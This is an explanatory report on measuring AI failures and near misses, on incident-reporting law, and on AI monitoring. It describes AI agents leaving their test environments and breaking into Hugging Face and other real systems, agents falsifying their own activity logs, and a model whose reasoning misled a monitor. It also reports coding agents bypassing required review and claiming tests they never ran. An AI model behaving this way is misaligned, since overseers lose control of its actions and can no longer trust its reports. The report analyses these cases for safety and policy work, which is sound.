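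The scheme also gives each class a numerical value so that analysts can add events together, and this value falls tenfold with each step. An I1 event counts for a tenth of an actual accident and an I4 event for one ten-thousandth, a thousandfold difference. It would take ten passes like this one to equal a child's death or life-changing injury if each is classed as I1, or 10,000 if each is classed as I4. The I4 figure is much closer to the earlier calculation's middle estimate of one serious injury in 31,000 passes, though that estimate used illustrative inputs.

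The classes require the analyst to list every safeguard and say whether it worked, and two analysts who disagree can find the entry they disagree about. They also keep a possible catastrophe visible when nobody can estimate its probability. But adding points, like multiplying probabilities, can mislead when safeguards fail together.

### Keeping separate accounts

An assessor can also report realized harm and expected harm side by side without adding them together. The first fleet would show no injuries and 0.1 expected deaths, and the second would show one minor injury and no expected deaths from this kind of failure. This prevents double counting and keeps disputed estimates out of the verified count. In the TransUnion case, the assessor would report 1,853 people harmed and 6,332 exposed to risk.

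If one system is better in both accounts, the assessor can rank it first without weights. Otherwise, a ranking requires weights, and people who need a ranking will make up their own, often without realizing it. The assessor can help by stating the weight at which the ranking would change. Here, the second fleet did worse only if a bruise matters more than a tenth of a death. Very few people would accept that, so the first fleet did worse, provided the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is roughly right.

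Separate accounts with a stated break-even weight are the best default for AI systems, because the probabilities are usually too uncertain for a single total. A company that must choose which fault to fix first will still need to estimate expected harm. The classes are most useful for sorting many reports quickly, before anyone has studied them in detail.

### How outcomes distort judgment

When risk and harm are reported separately, readers may give too much weight to the harm. Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) showed in five experiments with students how strongly outcomes affect people's judgment. In one case, a surgeon decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Participants rated the decision higher when told that the man had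 survived than when told that he had died.

The participants knew the same odds as the surgeon, so the outcome was no evidence of whether the decision was sensible. Most of those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but the outcomes affected them anyway. Other experiments in the series found the same bias in judgments of gambles for money.

Near misses have a similar effect. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to evaluate a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft because of time pressure. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the mission survived because of the sun's chance position. In a third, the sun was in a different position and the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager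 about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the failure.

In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a storm might damage it. Everyone had the same information about the odds, but those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. The same probability of damage felt less dangerous to them, though they didn't think damage was less probable.

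The wording of a report can affect how seriously readers take a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), found that people who had escaped earlier hurricanes were less inclined to protect themselves against the next one. The effect reversed when the description made clear how close the damage had come. One of the Austin passes could be described with equal accuracy as "Passed a stopped school bus, no collision" or "Passed a stopped school bus while a student was still in the road." The second description is less likely to reassure readers.

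These experiments used invented cases, and in most of them the participants knew the odds. Assessors of AI systems usually don't, so they can learn about the odds from outcomes. The assessor who thought the chance of death per failure was equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 should become about 97% confident in the higher figure if one of the 1,000 failures killed somebody. That death would be strong evidence that the system is dangerous. A thousand failures without a death would be fairly weak evidence that it is safe, and should lower confidence in the higher figure only to about 27%.

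### Should realized harm count for more?

Some people would give realized harm extra weight even after correcting for these biases, partly because it is easier to verify. An X-ray can confirm a broken arm, while a 1-in-10,000 chance of death comes from a model that somebody chose. In the school bus calculation, a company that halved each of the three probabilities would cut the estimated risk to an eighth, and an outsider would struggle to prove that any of them was wrong. An injury is harder to hide because the victim has a reason to complain.

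Victims also have claims that people who were merely at risk do not. The bruised passenger can ask for compensation, but the first fleet's expected one-tenth of a death has no identifiable victim who could do the same. Adler, a legal scholar writing about environmental risks, argues that we should judge how a government policy affects people's welfare by how things turn out for them, not by the chances they faced beforehand.

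These are good reasons to count risk and realized harm separately, but weaker reasons to give a possible death less weight when deciding what to fix. Nobody knows the outcome when making that decision, so it has to be based on probabilities. Counts of realized harm are also easier to manipulate than they seem. Companies can settle claims privately, and by the estimate Waymo uses, about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

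Giving realized harm extra weight also rewards luck, especially when the possible harm is greatest. Suppose a company worth $100 million runs a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year, or 1% of the expected harm. In most years its record will show no harm, and if the damage happens, the company won't be able to pay for it.

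To deal with unreliable estimates, an assessor can trust an estimate less when its inputs are untested and more when an outsider has checked them, for example on a test track. This is better than discounting every harm that didn't happen, since a risk that outsiders have measured well counts in full even if nobody has been hurt yet. The second fleet's operator still owes the bruised passenger compensation, but a regulator with only one team of investigators should send it to the first fleet.

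## Reporting failures that hurt no one

A regulator can send investigators to the more dangerous fleet only if it hears about that fleet's failures. Injured people usually complain, but a harmless failure may have no witness outside the company. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly require developers to report an incident only after it has caused serious harm. A breach in July 2026 showed how much those laws leave out.

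### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment without internet access. The agents left that environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

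The breach itself was a harm, so this failure doesn't strictly count as harmless. But the damage was small compared with what similar agents could do inside a hospital or a power company, and much of the alarm was about that potential.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's AI safety law, according to Mission Local. The office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is sensible, but in this incident models escaped their developer's control, which is one of the dangers named in the law.

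The public first learned of the breach from the victim. If the agents had left the test environment and then stopped, nobody outside OpenAI would have had anything to announce. Outsiders usually have nothing to report when a failure hurts no one, which is why voluntary disclosure works worst for such failures.

### Why California's law did not apply

Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognizes four kinds:

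1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
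4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three require actual harm, and the breach caused too little. That leaves the fourth, which Arnold and Llerena break into three conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every means available to finish the task. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a breach with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

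Evidence of deception grew stronger after the hearing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. Mission Local reports that they found the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying logs is difficult to describe as merely finishing the task, though it doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

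The developer has to judge all of this before it is required to report to the state, often before anyone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that the report should come first, because its purpose is to produce the information needed to judge how serious an incident was. The Legislature's findings, at the start of the law, describe reporting as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", but the definition mostly covers risks that have already caused harm.

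The law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A breach during testing might appear in these summaries. But the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments, and Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind can encourage companies to assess less.

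### How the bill lost most of its harmless incidents

Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the bill as it stood in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed it.

| Type of incident | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights | Any case | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
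| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any case outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July draft had two categories that required no harm. One was later removed, and the other gained the condition that causes the most difficulty in the Hugging Face case. Only the change to the threshold for catastrophic harm broadened what was covered. The July draft would probably have covered the breach, either as a loss of control that cost Hugging Face money or as deception.

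The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September 2025 that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. According to its list of changes, they limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

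The July draft's reporting requirement was arguably too broad. It would have required a report every time someone gained unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if an employee had just opened the wrong folder. Legislators could have excluded trivial cases by asking what would happen if the incident recurred, as the medical device rule does, but they instead required a report only after an injury.

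### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. An incident that falls below California's threshold is therefore also below the threshold in the other two states. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline helps only with incidents that the law covers.

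The European Union similarly narrowed its definition. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act counted near misses, defining a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The final Act of 2024 covers only incidents that lead to such harm, although it adds violations of laws protecting fundamental rights. Even the 2021 draft would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because its reporting duty applied to high-risk uses such as hiring software and it had no rules for general-purpose models.

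The final version of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The code calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

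OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI. That doesn't prove it was required to. GovAI adds that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. However, Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement. California could therefore learn about an incident at a California company from the Commission.

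### What the reformers want

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The company had fought an earlier bill and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This closely matches the Hugging Face breach, and a rule modelled on one incident may miss different kinds of incident in the future. But the definition has an advantage over the current law, since nobody would have to decide whether a model had intended to deceive anyone.

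Arnold and Llerena, of the legal think tank LawAI, would require a report of information likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risk. This could include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would still require a report, but a report could also be required without either. A state agency could adjust the list as people learned more, and could investigate when a report left out something important.

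GovAI makes the most direct proposal, which is to add near misses to the mandatory rules, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends:

- independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses
- better ways to identify whose agent was responsible
- rules about which data developers must keep
- a trial of legal protection for developers who report early and candidly
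- plans to fix each failure, with checks that the developer carried them out.

The table applies the current law and the three proposals to four events. Several entries are judgments because none of the proposals is a finished legal text.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI | Arnold and Llerena | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test enters another company's systems and does limited damage | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
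| A model leaves its test environment but reaches nobody else's systems | Probably not | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and the user notices | No | No | Probably not | Depends on the threshold |

The second event is the clearest case of failure without harm. It counts under OpenAI's proposal if "could" covers any model able to break into a third party's systems, but not if the word covers only actual attempts.

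Arnold and Llerena's test has a different weakness, because they expect some types of event to become less important to report once people understand them well. That makes sense for detailed investigations, but an assessor needs to count every repeat to calculate a failure rate. A law could stop requiring detailed reports of a familiar failure and still require a count of how often it happens.

GovAI called for independent investigators in response to the limits of the investigation that OpenAI allowed. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. They could explain much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

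California may soon widen its reporting rules. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also include mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

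By 1 December, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and Newsom was planning an executive order to help agencies prepare for them. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the new Legislature would take office on 7 December. Governor-elect Becerra has promised "full incident reporting", but whether that includes near misses will depend on the bill's definition. SB 53 also had a broader definition at first than in its final version.

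### Burden, secrets and too many reports

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations had objected to SB 53 even after the cuts. They argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error, and that hackers or foreign governments might steal sensitive reports from the state. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations.

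The complaint about deadlines is the weakest, because the law lets developers amend a report as they learn more. The complaint about secrecy is more serious, because a report on a near miss may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, which makes a state archive of these reports valuable to an attacker. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that doesn't protect the archive from hackers. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a confidential portal. The safest approach is to leave technical details out of the first report and let investigators see them at the company.

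Secrecy also keeps other developers from learning from the reports. From January 2027, the emergency office must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, anonymized and combined. If developers file nothing because nothing meets the threshold, the summary will show zero incidents for a period that included the Hugging Face breach.

The strongest objection to including near misses is over-reporting, because near misses can vastly outnumber harm events. If a state office received 5,000 reports a year and each took four hours to review, the office would need 20,000 hours, or about 11 full-time staff. If developers instead sent short notices that took ten minutes to read, and the office requested full reports on only the most worrying 2%, each needing 20 hours, the total would fall to about 2,800 hours, or fewer than two full-time staff.

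This works only if the short notice contains enough information to identify the right 2%. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar division, with quick notices for emergencies and periodic reports for most other events. A quarterly report also makes exposure easier to include, since a company can count its test runs once per report instead of once per incident.

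### Why a company might stay quiet

A developer that reports a harmless failure gives evidence to regulators, journalists and anyone who might sue it, while one that stays quiet usually faces no consequences because no victim comes forward. Arnold and Llerena observe that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Both responses were reasonable, but another company with a similar failure and no victim could have concluded from them that it was safer to stay quiet.

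A legal duty to report changes a developer's calculation only if breaking it costs enough. Suppose an honest report would cost a developer $2 million on average in legal fees and lost business. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the fine would be less than the cost of reporting even if the state always found out. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that can face the penalty, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. A company caught hiding a failure would also lose trust, which might cost far more than the fine, but the company may not expect to get caught.

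Legislators can raise the penalty for not reporting or lower the cost of reporting. If legal protection cut the average cost of a report to $200,000, reporting would be cheaper than staying silent whenever the company thought it had more than a 20% chance of getting caught and paying the full fine. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes such protection for developers that take part in a reporting system. It also suggests that they pay a deposit in advance and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith, so that staying silent would cost them money without anyone having to prove a violation.

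Protecting companies that report their failures can go too far. If reporting a breach also canceled the victim's right to compensation, Hugging Face would have to bear its own losses because OpenAI reported the breach. A better rule would stop the state from punishing a company for an unintentional failure that it reported promptly, while still letting victims claim compensation for actual damage.

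Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. This exchange could spread fixes quickly, but it doesn't give outsiders the data to calculate a failure rate.

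### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to their airline, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

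The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, the space agency NASA took over the collection of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation sends NASA a report of something that went wrong.
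2. NASA's analysts read it, contact the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove the reporter's identity.
3. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database.
4. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it generally waives the penalty, provided that the violation was unintentional and the reporter filed within ten days. Accidents and crimes get no protection.

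NASA's reporting system has received well over a million reports. Denmark provides a cleaner test of why people report. In 2001, it introduced confidentiality and protection from punishment for people who reported aviation incidents. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Nearly all of the increase must have come from the kinds of incidents that controllers had previously kept to themselves, because flying in Denmark had not become 60 times more dangerous.

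It is much harder to show that the reports saved lives. A note on the AI Incident Database's site credits aviation's safety record to the systematic study of accidents and incidents. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence about confidential reporting in particular. The risk of dying on a US airline flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry. But NASA's system was more than 20 years old by 1998, and airlines were also adopting better warning equipment and studying data from routine flights. Confidential reports probably helped engineers find hazards, but nobody can say how much of the drop they account for.

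Voluntary reports also don't show how often a problem occurs, as NASA warns users of its database. An AI regulator that copied the system would learn about new kinds of failure sooner, but it would still need mandatory failure counts and exposure data to tell whether those failures were becoming more common.

Anonymity is the hardest part to copy, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, whereas any of hundreds of thousands of American pilots could have written a given report. Anyone who read the news would recognize OpenAI in a report that "a developer's agents entered a model-hosting platform in July." Protection from penalties would therefore have to provide most of the reassurance that pilots get from anonymity.

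In aviation, individuals can file reports as well as airlines. SB 53 protects employees who warn the state about danger only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also believe that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reports a single harmless escape from a test environment might not qualify, whereas NASA's system would accept a pilot's report of an equally minor mistake.

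### A model report

SB 53 requires an incident report to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Those fields would help an official decide whom to call, but they don't show how often a failure happens or how bad it could have been. The report below, from a fictional developer, covers one kind of failure over three months.

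| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Events | In 18 test runs, an agent left its isolated environment. An outer firewall stopped 15 of the agents, and three reached the internet |
| Exposure | 200,000 test runs from July to September in which agents had network tools, all with version 3 of the model |
| Detection method | An automated monitor checked every run. It caught 45 of 50 escapes that staff had staged to test it. Staff also read 2,000 randomly chosen runs that the monitor had not flagged, and found no escapes |
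| Realized harm | None found. Staff traced all three agents that reached the internet, and none had entered another organization's systems |
| Estimated potential harm | 0.15 breaches of outside systems expected in the three months, or 0.9 without the firewall. At an assumed $2 million per breach, that is $300,000 or $1.8 million |
| Uncertainty | The rate is 5 to 14 detected escapes per 100,000 runs. The number of undetected escapes could be 2 or 300. The cost per breach is a guess |

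The developer estimated the potential harm by re-running each escape ten times in a simulated internet with no firewall. In 9 of the 180 re-runs, or 5%, the agent broke into a simulated company. Three agents had actually reached the internet, so the expected number of breaches was 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. If all 18 had reached it, the expected number would have been 18 × 0.05 = 0.9. Reporting both figures separates the danger of the model's behavior from the protection the firewall provided. The 5% is less certain than the number of re-runs suggests, because they all started from the same 18 escapes. If one escape produced all nine break-ins, the estimate depends on a single case.

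The range for undetected escapes is wide because two checks support very different conclusions. The monitor caught 90% of the staged escapes, which suggests that it caught 18 of about 20 real ones and missed two. But staff may have staged escapes that were easier to spot than real ones. The random check doesn't have that problem, but it was small. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 2,000 runs is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 2,000, which would mean 300 missed escapes in 200,000 runs. To rule out more than 18 missed escapes, staff would have to read about 33,000 runs. A regulator who saw this entry would know to request a larger random check before a better firewall.

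The whole table could be published without helping an attacker, since it doesn't reveal how the agents got out. The developer could explain that to the regulator in confidence and provide logs of the 18 runs. The line on detection also protects a developer whose count rises because it improved its monitor. Without that line, developers would have a reason not to improve their monitors.

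## Applying the measures to frontier models

Real developers rarely have every figure in that model report, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published enough about their own models' failures to apply rates, records of intervention and counterfactual estimates to frontier models. All three measures are useful, but their results depend on the denominator and the baseline even more than they do for cars.

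### One run in 23,500, or 82% of runs

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In three incidents, a model had gained access to a real organization's systems. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One incident happened in four separate runs and the others in one run each, so the rate was

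6 / 141,006 = about 1 run in 23,500

In September, Anthropic published a much higher figure for Claude Mythos 5, the model behind one of those incidents. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. The runs used a simulated exercise rather than the original test. Anthropic had built the exercise so that the model could solve it only by going outside its stated limits, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior.

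The second rate is nearly 20,000 times the first, but both can be right because they have different denominators.

harmful runs / all runs = share of runs with a trap × share of trapped runs in which the model does harm

A model is trapped when it can reach real systems but can't make progress on its intended target. Every September run simulated this situation, while most of the July runs probably didn't involve it. If models did harm in 82% of trapped runs, about seven trapped runs would produce six harmful ones. But four of the six involved an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which did severe harm in 22% of the simulated runs. At that rate, it would take about 27 trapped runs to produce six harmful ones. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment, and that the auditor probably pushed the simulated harm rates above what a fixed test would produce.

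The July rate shows how often Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic ran them, ended in a break-in. The September rate shows how Mythos 5 tends to behave once it is in a trap, which matters to anyone relying on the model's restraint if an isolated environment fails. Neither rate applies to ordinary users, because the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

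The July rate is also less certain than it looks, because in four of the six runs the same model attacked the same company in the same exercise. Treating all six runs as independent gives a 95% Poisson interval from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. Counting those four runs as one event leaves three events and gives an interval from about 1 in 227,000 to 1 in 16,000.

In August, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases as severe. Seven harmful runs in 481 million is 1 in 69 million, which makes the models look about 3,000 times safer than the July rate did. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to break into anything, so this is the same mistake as dividing Austin's school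 bus passes by Waymo's national mileage. All seven runs were in tests built by one outside partner, so the number of runs of those tests would be a better denominator.

### What zero alerts can mean

Monitoring alerts are the closest counterpart to human takeovers. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads what an agent has done and alerts a person if something looks wrong. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on its monitoring of tens of millions of internal coding sessions. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because of deliberate tests, and none set off an alert of the highest severity. If there were 30 million sessions, about one in 30,000 set off a moderate alert.

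The count of zero alerts is harder to interpret because it depends on what share of the most serious cases the monitor catches. By the rule of three, zero alerts are compatible with an average of up to about three detectable cases over the period. Dividing that limit by the share the monitor catches gives the limit for all such cases.

| Share of top-level cases the monitor catches | Cases compatible with zero alerts |
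|---|---|
| 100% | Up to 3 |
| 50% | Up to 6 |
| 10% | Up to 30 |
| 1% | Up to 300 |

Monitoring more sessions lowers the possible rate of serious cases but doesn't change these numbers. If a model could reliably evade the monitor, the monitor would detect none of its serious cases, and zero alerts would be no evidence that there were none. OpenAI also said less than 0.1% of its coding traffic was outside the monitoring system, mostly from unusual setups. In 30 million sessions, that could be as many as 30,000 unmonitored sessions.

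Anthropic provides rare evidence about how much a monitor misses. It ran one of its monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents from July. The monitor would have flagged two and would probably have missed the third, the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. Two out of three is compatible with a true catch rate from 9% to 99%.

The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it read the model's written reasoning, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. In another incident, the monitor probably caught the problem only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. OpenAI's monitor also read the agents' reasoning, so it may have had a similar weakness.

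Deliberate tests, such as the staged escapes in the fictional developer's report, don't belong in an estimate of how often agents misbehave on their own, but they can help show what share of misbehavior a monitor misses.

Researchers who examined 8,600 real coding sessions in 2026 found serious problems far more often. One model judged each session against written criteria, and a second argued against every severe rating. In sessions from a public dataset, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight, for example by merging code into a project's main version without the required approval. Severe overselling, in which an agent made seriously misleading claims about its work, appeared in 1.8% of sessions. Some agents, for example, reported tests they had never run.

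The study's rate of severe evasion is hundreds of times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. This doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behaved better, because the two projects covered different agents and users and used different thresholds for what counted. A moderate alert at OpenAI may require much worse behavior than a "severe" case in the study.

The 1.9% also understates how often agents severely evade review when there is one, because it counts many sessions that had no review to evade. If a fifth of the sessions had some kind of check, agents severely evaded it in about 9.5% of those sessions. Nearly half of the severe cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit rules about code review. Someone who compared users without considering this might conclude that clear rules make agents disobey them.

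### Rerunning a transcript

When a person takes over from Waymo's driving software, Waymo's engineers let the software continue in a simulator to estimate what the takeover prevented. Researchers can similarly stop a recorded run of an AI agent at a chosen point, change part of what the model has seen, and let it continue many times. Another model can simulate the computers the agent contacts.

Reruns can reveal when a good outcome was lucky. In July, Anthropic reported that an internal research model, the most recent of the three involved, had stopped its attack after recognizing that the target was a real company. Anthropic cautiously noted that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better. In September, Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had backed off, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. It might have stopped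 later in some of the others, but its restraint had looked much more dependable in the original transcript than it was.

Researchers can also use reruns to test what would have prevented a failure. For Mythos 5, they added stronger signs that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, with or without the added signs. When told unmistakably that the system was real, it never continued by the same route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was real, so further signs made little difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it touched the target from 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition cut it to zero.

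Replacing the model tests another counterfactual: whether a newer model would have done the same. The table gives the approximate share of reruns in which each model did not take the next harmful step.

| Recorded run | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 incident | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model incident | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 incident | 17% | 48% | 82% |

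The first row alone suggests that Opus 5 had solved the problem, while the second suggests that it hadn't improved at all. These reruns covered only a single turn, and each new model continued from actions that a different model had taken. Opus 5 might never have reached the same point on its own, or might have caused trouble somewhere else.

Even a perfect rerun would measure only how often the model fails, not how much damage would follow. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to inspect it. One of those systems still leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into a company's database. To estimate the potential harm, an assessor would need to know how many ordinary computers might have installed the software in that time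 and what it could have reached on them. That depends on other people's behavior, which is as hard to model here as in traffic.

### Small failures on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder cases. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic security flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around limits on what it could read or download. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

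Anthropic concluded that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It also considered the behavior much less severe, in terms of both alignment and security, than the earlier break-ins. These judgments are distinct because the first is about realized harm and the second is about what the behavior indicates about the model. An official may lose a few minutes to one wrongly submitted form, but 100,000 such forms could overwhelm an office. Applying the recurrence test that regulators use for medical devices would mean considering what would happen if the model kept doing this at the scale of its normal use.

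Anthropic didn't name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders can't ask the organizations whether they agree that the impact was minimal.

### Misuse and marginal risk

Transcript reruns are less useful when the danger comes from what a person does with a model's help. For example, a chatbot's answer may contribute to an attack months later, or the attacker may have found the same information elsewhere. Researchers therefore estimate *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. If each attempt at an attack has the same chance of success, the formula is

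marginal risk = (attempts with the model × success rate with it − attempts without it × success rate without it) × severity

An *uplift trial* measures the two success rates. Researchers give volunteers a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and randomly assign them to work either with the model or with only the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the groups probably comes from the model and not from the volunteers' skills.

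In a hypothetical trial, 100 people attempt a task using a model and 100 attempt it using only the internet. Eighteen people in the first group and 12 in the second complete it, an uplift of six percentage points. But the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +16 points, so the model might be useless or might more than double people's chances. Reliably detecting a six-point difference would take about 550 people in each group. A developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" from the 200-person trial, even though the trial couldn't rule out a large effect.

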